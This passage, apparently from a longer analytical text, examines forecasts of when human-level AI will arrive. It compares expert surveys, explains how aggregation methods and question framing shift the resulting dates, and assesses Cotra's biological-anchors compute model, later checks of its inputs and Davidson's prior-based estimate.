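| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | People at two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors | 170 | Machines do most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 | Every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2138 |
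| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | As in 2016 | 2059 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at the same five conferences and in the same journal | 1,580 | As in 2016 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first two surveys in the table asked about different milestones, so the two-decade gap between their dates doesn't by itself show that forecasts moved later. Both used the name "high-level machine intelligence", but Müller and Bostrom's machine only had to match a typical worker in most professions, which is a much lower bar than the AI Impacts milestone. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were also an unusual group. Of the 170 respondents, the 72 who had attended conferences on AGI gave a median date of 2040, and the 29 from among the most cited authors gave a median of 2050.

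The four AI Impacts surveys are easier to compare because their questions are nearly identical, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains for the first three. The date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37. The date then moved 12 years earlier in 2023 and another five in 2024, which left a wait of 18 years. The obvious explanation for the larger jump is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to the answers. They report a shift of 13 years rather than 12 because they recalculated the 2022 date as 2060 after small changes to their code.

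The long period without change in the combined forecast hid a large shift among some respondents. In 2019 another group of researchers put the same question to new respondents, whose combined answer was 2060, close to the 2016 result. The group also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that these people's combined date moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in 2019.

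### Who answers

Most of the people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't reply. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In 2024 it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 answers and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey. Low response rates would bias the results if people who expect AI soon are more likely to answer than people who don't. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates. This eases the concern for characteristics like country and seniority, but the opinions of people who didn't answer remain unknown.

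The choice of whom to invite may matter more. The surveys reach people who publish papers, and the companies that build the most capable systems have published less and less at these conferences, so Portfolio reports that their staff are probably under-represented. These staff see new systems months before anyone else and may therefore know more about the next few years. But their employers profit from high expectations, and people who expect AI soon may be more likely to take such jobs. Including more of them would probably make the predicted date earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

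Forecasts also differ by where researchers studied. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. There is no obvious reason why a degree from one continent should give a researcher better evidence about the date.

### How thousands of answers become one date

No respondent to the 2023 survey had to give the date 2047. AI Impacts calculated it in three steps:

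1. *Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability*, for example a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60.
2. *A curve fills in the other years.* AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. If t is the number of years from now, the probability density is f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k)θ^k), where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1.
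3. *The curves are averaged.* For each future year, AI Impacts takes the mean of the probabilities that all the respondents' curves give for HLMI by that year. The date for HLMI is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

The second step involves more guesswork than it seems to. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points. More seriously, it may have to extend far beyond the respondent's answers. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 50. A gamma distribution with k = 0.9 and θ = 285 gives 5%, 9% and 20% for those periods, and reaches 50% after about 170 years. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, fits the same answers slightly better and reaches 50% after about 270 years. The respondent gave no probabilities beyond 50 years,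 so the hundred-year difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve. Both curves also eventually approach 100%, so neither can represent the view that HLMI may never come.

The third step, averaging the respondents' chances, is also a choice, and taking the median can give a different date. Suppose five respondents give HLMI by 2045 chances of 95%, 90%, 30%, 20% and 15%. The mean is 50%, so AI Impacts' method gives 2045 as the group's date. The median respondent gives only 30%. If that respondent's chance reaches 50% in 2070 and the five are still in the same order, the median gives 2070. If three of the five gave high chances and two gave low ones, the median would give the earlier date.

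Müller and Bostrom instead took each person's 50% year and reported the median, 2040. The mean was 2081, because a few people gave dates centuries away. A newspaper could have reported either figure as the experts' average.

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He took the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean, though he was "quite uncertain" which method was better. To show how much the respondents disagreed, he also plotted the band containing the middle half of the individual curves, whereas earlier charts had shown a few curves chosen at random.

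His larger change was to combine the questions on HLMI and full automation of labour into one estimate. He reasoned that publishing two results without a headline figure let readers choose the one they preferred, and he found that writers had reported the HLMI date far more often. The paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed of 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so many people have probably seen only the earlier of the survey's two dates. If the 2023 curves for HLMI and full automation of labour count equally, the combined curve must reach 50% between 2047 and 2116. For anyone who thinks the two questions describe nearly the same event, 2047 is therefore the early end of what the respondents said.

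A large sample can also make the result look more certain than it is. The confidence interval around the combined forecast is narrower in the 2023 chart than in the 2022 chart only because more people answered. The interval shows how precisely AI Impacts has measured average opinion. Respondents' own forecasts had not converged, and surveying more people would not make HLMI easier to predict.

### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

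AI Impacts asks about every date in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent to one of them. In the *fixed-probabilities framing*, respondents estimate the number of years until the probability of an event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed-years framing*, they estimate the probability that the event will happen within given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

In 2023, the combined answer to the fixed-probabilities version reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while the answer to the fixed-years version reached it after 34 years, in 2057. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions, and anyone with a definite forecast in mind would have described the same curve in either version. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had found a difference in the same direction.

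It isn't clear why this happens. People who see a list of periods may treat the longest as a reasonable outer limit, or may avoid extreme probabilities when they are unsure. The fixed-years version also covers only the next 50 years, so the later part of a sceptic's forecast depends on the fitted curve, as in the example above. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which makes the 2047 date a compromise between contradictory answers.

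This also affects comparisons with Müller and Bostrom, who asked only for years. The comparable 2023 figure is 2040, the same year their respondents gave a decade earlier for a much easier milestone.

### Tasks or occupations

The difference between tasks and occupations is even larger. In the 2016 survey, the predicted date for full automation of labour was 77 years later than the date for HLMI. The gap was 105 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The 2024 gap is still three times as long as the expected wait for HLMI.

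In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds a possible explanation to those that Grace and colleagues suggest. Respondents may expect that people will always reserve some jobs for themselves. If law or custom keeps even one occupation closed to machines, a respondent might say that full automation will take centuries even if machines could do all the work. But that answer would be about adoption, which the question excluded.

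The respondents' examples suggest another explanation. Before giving a date for full automation of labour, they had to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many of these researchers chose work close to their own. People know the difficult parts of their own job and may see only the routine parts of other people's. A respondent who has just thought about everything a mathematician or programmer does may give a late date for all occupations, while one who reads "every task" may picture an ordinary task.

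### How much the experts know

These inconsistencies suggest that most respondents have no date in mind beforehand and work one out when asked, so the order and wording of the questions affect their answers. The two framings in 2023 produced dates 17 years apart. The HLMI date changed by the same amount between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, an eventful period for AI.

Averaging the answers doesn't remove errors caused by a question's framing. If one researcher's estimate is 20 years too early and another's is 20 years too late, their errors cancel. But framing shifts most people's answers in the same direction, so it shifts the average too, however many people answer. The number of researchers surveyed is therefore little reason to trust any particular year from these surveys.

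Other answers also suggest some confusion. The 2023 survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of some input, such as funding or research effort. Far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, meaning that halving the input would have made no difference or stopped progress completely. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. The survey also repeated questions about 32 narrower tasks from 2022. The expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. These changes can be consistent, because HLMI depends on the hardest tasks, which may not have been on the list. Still, it seems unlikely that many respondents estimated the date for HLMI by combining their expectations for particular tasks.

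The changes between surveys are more informative than the predicted years. Bias from the wording should be roughly the same each time AI Impacts asks the same question, so comparing its surveys largely removes it. In 2023, even the framing that produced later forecasts gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from both framings combined in 2022. Researchers clearly came to expect HLMI sooner after 2022, but it is much less clear whether they expected it in the 2040s.

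Inconsistent answers also don't show that the true date is later than the surveys suggest, because greater uncertainty widens a forecast in both directions.

### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also cover narrower achievements, and some of those predictions can now be compared with what happened. The dates in this table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, and are rounded to the nearest year.

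| Milestone | 50% chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes shop employee | 2022 | Robots were still much slower in 2022 |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
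| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 |
| Write a novel that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | No known case by October 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 in 2025, on a paper where the best human scored 90 |

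If the respondents judged their uncertainty well, about half of all the milestones should arrive before their median dates, so a milestone that arrives a few years early isn't evidence of a bad forecast. The six here are too few to test whether half do. The Putnam result is stronger evidence of error, because the wait was about nine years instead of 34. The laundry forecast was too early. On the whole, the respondents underestimated how fast AI would improve at work done in words and symbols and, at least in the case of laundry, overestimated how fast robots would improve.

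Some of the 10% dates have also passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave their milestone a 10% chance by 2022, and respondents to the first AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. Neither happened, but both groups had considered that 90% likely, so this is hardly evidence for or against their forecasts.

The largest error may be about research mathematics. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. In December 2024, the median date was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The date had moved about four years later, while the date for HLMI had moved five years earlier.

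In September 2026, 21 months after the fourth survey, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October the company claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, the model reached the milestone about 28 years before the respondents' median date.

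Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the Navier–Stokes solution. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved the problem and that formal validation could take several years. The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication and then won general acceptance over at least two years. Some of the October results come with proofs that a computer has checked line by line, which leaves much less room for error, though someone still has to confirm that the statement proved matches the original problem. OpenAI has said that the results without such a proof could contain mistakes. Even if the Navier–Stokes solution fails, one of the other results might count as solving a long-standing problem, depending on how important the problem has to be.

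Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

The forecast was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the fourth survey. Its respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics. Both could be right, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still need years to solve a problem that has defeated all of them. Different respondents may also have answered the two questions, since in 2023 each person saw only four of the tasks and each task got about 250 answers. But if machines outdid every mathematician and people could run them in large numbers, twelve years would be a long time for them to go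 without solving one such problem.

A 28-year error about mathematics doesn't imply an equally large error about HLMI. Programs can often check mathematical answers, so developers can train AI on huge numbers of attempts, and mathematics requires no physical work. HLMI also covers surgery, house wiring and laundry, and its date depends on whichever task AI takes longest to master. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need 17 years to install the wiring in a new house. They may have been much too pessimistic about mathematics and still roughly right about wiring.

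### Doubts about present methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field that included a survey. In it, 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. The survey had no question about when AGI would arrive, though journalists often quote it against early dates.

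This opinion about what AGI requires doesn't determine when someone expects it to arrive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling present methods will be enough, and that if it is, AGI will arrive within ten years. She thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI needs a new idea, and that if it does, researchers have a 50% chance of finding the idea and building AGI in those ten years. She therefore gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). She belongs to the 76%, but her median date is less than ten years away. Someone else could agree with her about scaling and expect the new idea to take a century.

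It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Between 2024 and 2025, AI companies went from mainly training larger models on more text to also training them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Researchers might disagree about whether this continues the old approach or is the new idea that was missing. AI companies look for new methods while they scale up the old ones, so the question is about a future in which they stop looking for new ones.

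In a small poll in October 2026, some researchers combined doubts about present methods with early dates for AGI. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives the results. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. About 66% said that it already exists (22%) or expected it within two years (24%) or in three to five years (19%). These two groups add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the researchers must think both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it is already here or at most five years away.

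## Estimates from the computing power needed to train a human-level system

A model's prediction is easier to check than a survey respondent's, because anyone can change an input and see how much the predicted date changes. Kurzweil's argument was an early example of such a model, but it estimated only the computing power needed to run a program as capable as a brain. By 2020 AI companies were building capable programs by training neural networks, so forecasters began to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system.

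Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. The medium-sized computers that can run GPT-3 would have needed decades or centuries to train it, so OpenAI trained it on a much larger one.

Researchers had also learned how the results of training depend on the amount of computation. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a language model's *loss*, L, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls in a regular way as the training computation, C, grows:

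L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and the pattern held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such patterns *scaling laws*. Loss improved predictably, but it didn't meet Muehlhauser's other condition for a forecast, because nobody knew what loss would imply human-level AI, and forecasters still had to get that threshold from another source.

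### Cotra's six estimates of the requirement

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the computing power needed to train a human-level system. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she presented a model that became known as "biological anchors" and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. She pictured this impact coming from many copies of a single trained model that could do almost everything remote workers can do. This is an easier target than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes physical work.

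*Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, divides her problem into two parts: how much computation it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and when somebody could afford it.

Her main estimate of the requirement goes through five steps, with the numbers rounded here to powers of ten:

1. *The brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.* Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put the figure between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. The brain has about 10¹⁵ connections, each carries roughly one signal a second, and a signal is worth about one operation.
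2. *An artificial system needs about 10¹⁶.* Cotra added an order of magnitude because engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's.
3. *Such a system has about 10¹⁵ parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This assumes about ten operations per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹² parameters.
4. *A model of that size needs about 10¹⁴ training examples.* This comes from the scaling laws, which relate the size of a model to the data it needs.
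5. *Each example lasts H seconds.* H is the *effective horizon length*, or roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

The training requirement is then 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁴ × H, or H × 10³⁰ operations. The seconds are "subjective". For a language model, one subjective second means processing as much text as a person reads in a second, which is three or four words.

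Cotra considered H her largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback on each prediction almost at once, so H is about one second. If the only way to learn to run a company is to run one and see whether it survives, H could be years. She considered values from one second to 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) and split this range into three anchors. Three more anchors use other biological comparisons.

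| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by the age of 32, after adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | H is between 1 and 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H is between 1,000 and a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
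| Long horizon | H is between a million and a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

These weights come from Epoch AI's summary. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported 20% for the short horizon and 15% for the long one, the reverse of Epoch's figures. Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

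The lifetime anchor shows how much these medians depend on judgement. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴, a few times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If that were enough, somebody should have been close to building transformative AI already. Partly for this reason, and partly because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones, Cotra raised the median by four orders of magnitude.

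The evolution anchor assumes that all the animals alive at any moment together perform about 10²⁵ operations a second, and have done so for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra got the first figure by treating the average animal as a nematode worm, since worms vastly outnumber animals with large brains. The genome anchor takes only the number of parameters from biology and estimates the amount of training data from scaling laws, with a long horizon. It is hard to see why the genome should give the right number of parameters, because it also encodes organs such as the kidneys, and some plants have much larger genomes than people do.

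### From the requirement to a year

To find out when somebody could afford the training, Cotra projected three trends:

- *The price of computing.* She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and that the price would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- *Spending.* She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. The cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. At its height, the Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of American GDP.
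- *Algorithms.* She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, up to a ceiling that differed between anchors.

A simplified calculation for one requirement shows how these combine. Suppose that transformative AI takes 10³⁵ operations with 2020 algorithms, a figure near the middle of Cotra's range. By 2025 the price of computing has halved twice, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, each operation achieves as much as four did in 2020, so effective compute is 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. If spending then grows 1.41-fold a year, and hardware and algorithms each improve 1.32-fold a year, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32). It must grow about 60 million-fold to reach 10³⁵, which takes 20 years, until 2045.

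This calculation leaves out Cotra's ceilings, which would delay the date slightly. Her full model repeats the calculation for every possible requirement and weights the results by probability. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid seeming too precise. She thought the probabilities were too high for early dates, because the model left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

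Cotra's method, like Kurzweil's, takes a threshold from the brain and looks for the year in which a rising curve crosses it. They also roughly agree about the brain, since Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ operations a second. But Kurzweil left out the computation needed for training. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁷ operations a second is ten times as fast as Cotra's model requires, yet it would need about 300,000 years to perform the 10³⁰ operations that train the model with the shortest horizon. This plausibly explains why machines as powerful as a brain had existed for years without producing human-level AI.

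She also replaced Kurzweil's single estimates of the threshold with probabilities, to show how unsure she was. Kurzweil was right that rapid growth makes errors in the threshold less important, but large errors still matter. At 2.5-fold growth a year, each order of magnitude takes about two and a half years, so the 13 orders of magnitude between the medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors take about 33 years. The gap gets longer once spending can no longer double every two years.

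### Whether the comparison with biology constrains the date

Yudkowsky's 2021 criticism of this model, which also set out his three factors, was mainly about the anchors. Moravec had matched a computer's power to a brain's, but couldn't predict from this when AI would arrive. Adding the computation needed for training corrects one omission, but Yudkowsky thought the deeper mistake was to expect any biological quantity to equal the corresponding quantity for a machine that works differently. Evolution produced the human brain by random variation and selection over hundreds of millions of years. He saw no reason why evolution should have used about as much computation as engineers need, since engineers can think about what they are doing.

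Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and that ships keep getting bigger, so he predicts that spaceships will arrive in the year ships become as large as the Moon. His trend in ship size may be accurate, but space travel depends on rockets rather than size.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone would still be training neural networks by 2020 methods in 2050. AI researchers had changed their basic approach several times before. If the current approach needed thirty years, they would have that long to find a better one, so he expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra expected it. The next approach might instead need more computation, as neural networks had needed more than Moravec allowed for. Yudkowsky accepted this possibility, but he thought new ideas would, on balance, make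 machine learning less like evolution and more like a child's learning, and so reduce the computation required.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, called the method's forecast the one he found most informative, with some caveats. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out to him. He still found the method useful because he wanted limits on the date more than a best guess.

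The date when training one gigantic model becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, provided that this brute-force approach works at all. A better idea would only make transformative AI cheaper. Cotra gave an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 techniques would be enough without an astronomical amount of computation, which leaves a 20% chance that the limit doesn't hold.

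Two arguments persuaded Alexander in 2022 that the anchors were somewhat informative. First, Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, compared evolved and engineered systems and found that nature usually did better by a few orders of magnitude, a gap small enough to fit within the error bars. Second, Carl Shulman held, much as Hanson did, that new methods tend to follow increases in computing power. If so, the Victorian scientist's mistake is less likely in AI. Alexander still hardly changed his own forecast, because 2052 was close to what he already expected.

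That closeness was one of Yudkowsky's complaints. He cited a saying that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. With so many adjustable inputs, a modeller can drift towards a respectable answer without meaning to. But the inputs were public, and Alexander changed several at once. He shifted weight towards the lifetime anchor, cut the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and assumed faster algorithmic progress and a slower fall in computing prices. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because his changes pulled in opposite directions.

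Yudkowsky is right that biology can't determine the year human-level AI will arrive. The computing requirement varies by nine orders of magnitude depending on the assumed horizon length alone, and no measurement of the brain narrows that range. The replies support the weaker claim that, if scaling works at all, transformative AI should become affordable within decades rather than millennia.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

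In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her most important reason was that she now pictured an easier milestone. In 2020 she had thought a transformative model would have to automate most scientific work, but by 2022 she thought automating most of AI research might be enough. If AI developers needed ten more years to build an artificial scientist, AI systems that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year.

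The easier milestone also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had given weight to long ones mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does, and that practising this in training would take a long time per example. A model that wrote code for AI experiments could do without that ability, because it could learn from huge amounts of existing code and quickly test whether its own code worked. She therefore gave explicit weight to the new possibility that a brain-sized model needs little more training per example than GPT-3 did.

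Several smaller corrections also moved her forecast earlier. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, equivalent to about two and a half years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. She had also assumed that spending and research would follow existing trends, without accounting for profitable AI products attracting more of both. Progress in deep learning had not stalled, and models had improved on some tests faster than forecasters predicted.

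A discovery in 2022 moved Cotra the other way. Researchers at DeepMind found that companies had been training language models that were too large, with too little data. Earlier scaling laws implied that the data should grow as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, but the new result, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, was that it should grow in proportion to N. Cotra had fixed N by reference to the brain, so the discovery of a more efficient way to train models had the odd effect of raising her estimates of the data and computation needed.

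A reader objected that a discovery that makes training more efficient can't be a reason to expect AI later. The new scaling law increases the computing power needed to train a model of a given size, which supports a later date, but reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, which supports an earlier one. Since users care about performance, the objection seems stronger, unless there is independent evidence that a human-level model has to be as large as a brain.

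In her new forecast, the probability rose by nearly 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 a year in the 2040s. When readers questioned the sudden slowdown, Cotra explained that spending was growing quickly from a low level and couldn't do so for long. If transformative AI hadn't arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, companies would already be spending tens of billions of dollars to train a model, and each further increase would be harder. She also acknowledged that she might be too slow to revise her forecast because a large change would make her earlier work look worse, and that having friends who mostly expected AI soon might push her the other way.

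### Checking the inputs

By 2025 researchers could compare the model's inputs with five years of measurements. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concluded that Cotra had forecast spending and the price of computing well but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI measured an improvement of about 200%, or a tripling every year. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold he calculated from Cotra's inputs. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

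Cotra's projection that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 was reasonably close. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025.

She had admitted to doing "very little research" on algorithms and spending less time on them than on any other main input. She relied mainly on the image-recognition study by Hernandez and Brown, but lengthened its halving time from 16 months to two to three years for two reasons. Researchers can aim directly at a narrow test with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Transformative AI might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

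Her caution explains less than half of the error. Halving every 16 months corresponds to an improvement of 68% a year, so the unadjusted figure would also have been much too low. Alexander argues that the measured rate depends on the task. Matching an old image program was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less computing power. The most advanced systems had far more room for improvement, and their rate turned out to be much higher.

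We can see how much this input matters by having algorithms in the earlier example improve threefold a year from 2020 and keeping everything else the same.

| | Cotra's assumption | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute in 2025 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |
| Growth per year after 2025 | 2.5-fold | 5.6-fold |
| Growth still needed to reach 10³⁵ | 60 million-fold | 1 million-fold |
| Date | 2045 | 2033 |

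The 12-year change depends on algorithms continuing to improve at that rate. They would have to become about 1.6 million times as efficient between 2020 and 2033, whereas Cotra assumes a gain of only about a thousandfold by 2045. If a thousandfold gain is the limit, faster progress only reaches it sooner, and the date stays at 2045. Five years of measurements establish the recent rate but provide little evidence about the limit.

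If the right-hand column is roughly accurate, companies had ten times the lifetime anchor's median computing requirement by 2025 and did not get transformative AI, which is evidence against that anchor. Alexander also thinks the shortest horizons are ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. He thinks horizons of years are unlikely to be necessary, since most projects break down into shorter pieces. That leaves something close to the medium-horizon anchor, and he found that using something like it alone would barely change the model's date.

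Another check used a successor to Cotra's model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 for Open Philanthropy. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to automate all cognitive work would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to automate a fifth of it. With its original inputs, the model gave a date of 2040 for AI able to automate the whole economy. John Crox updated the inputs in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). He estimated that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. His average date was 2030, and his scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035.

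Alexander overstates the effect of the measurements when he cites 2030 as the date the model gives once it has the right numbers for compute and algorithms. In Crox's calculation, correcting the growth rates brought the date forward only to late 2034. Adding his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which he admitted was hard to support with data, brought it to late 2028. He then got back to an average of 2030 by allowing for slower growth and a range of scenarios. He expected growth to slow because, at the current pace, companies would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for a single generation of models after about 2030.

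The measurements move the date earlier by several years, and judgement about present abilities moves it by several more. The measurements also expose a flaw in how Cotra expressed her uncertainty. She gave a range of values for the training requirement but only a single path for the price of computing and for algorithms, and Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research judged her forecast overconfident for that reason. A pseudonymous critic, Nostalgebraist, had complained earlier that her forecast for algorithms depended on one paper about image recognition. If she had treated a tripling every year as a serious possibility, her model would have given much more probability to the 2030s. Instead, it gave less than 10% to human-level AI arriving by the dates many forecasters now consider most likely.

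In 2022 Cotra moved her forecast to an earlier date, chiefly because she was forecasting an easier milestone. Faster past progress in algorithms was not among her main reasons, and a reader had to ask whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years when newer data suggested every year. Her revised forecast fits events better, but this does not show that the original model's structure was right. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this type now centre on the 2030s, and argue that independent researchers should test them as severely as others test climate models.

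### Davidson's estimate from past effort

In March 2021 Davidson published *Report on Semi-informative Priors*, a forecast for Open Philanthropy that doesn't rely on estimates about the brain. It describes what someone should expect if they know only how long people have been trying to build AGI and how often ambitious research projects succeed. Davidson defined AGI as a system or group of systems that can do any cognitive task a person can, at least as cheaply.

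The method extends a rule by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. Let p be the chance of success in the first year of trying. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

P = 1 / (1/p + n)

If p, the chance of AGI in the first year, is 1/100, the yearly chance drops to 1/110 after ten failed years and 1/200 after a hundred. Each failure is evidence that the problem is harder than it might have been, so the chance falls, though slowly. Laplace's original rule amounts to setting p at 1/2, which Davidson rejected as absurd. He looked at how often research fields achieve their central aims, how often technologies transform society and how long mathematicians take to prove famous conjectures, and settled on values of p between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 near the middle.

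He started the clock in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. With p = 1/300, the chance of failing in all of the next 16 years as well is

(363/364) × (364/365) × … × (378/379) = 363/379, or about 95.8%

The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. It rises to about 9% with p = 1/100 and falls to about 1.5% with p = 1/1,000.

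Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was higher, at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. It was higher because a calendar year is a poor measure of effort. Far more people work on AI now than in the 1960s, and they use vastly more computing power. If each 1% increase in research effort or computation counts as an attempt, the years to 2036 contain many more attempts than 16 typical past years.

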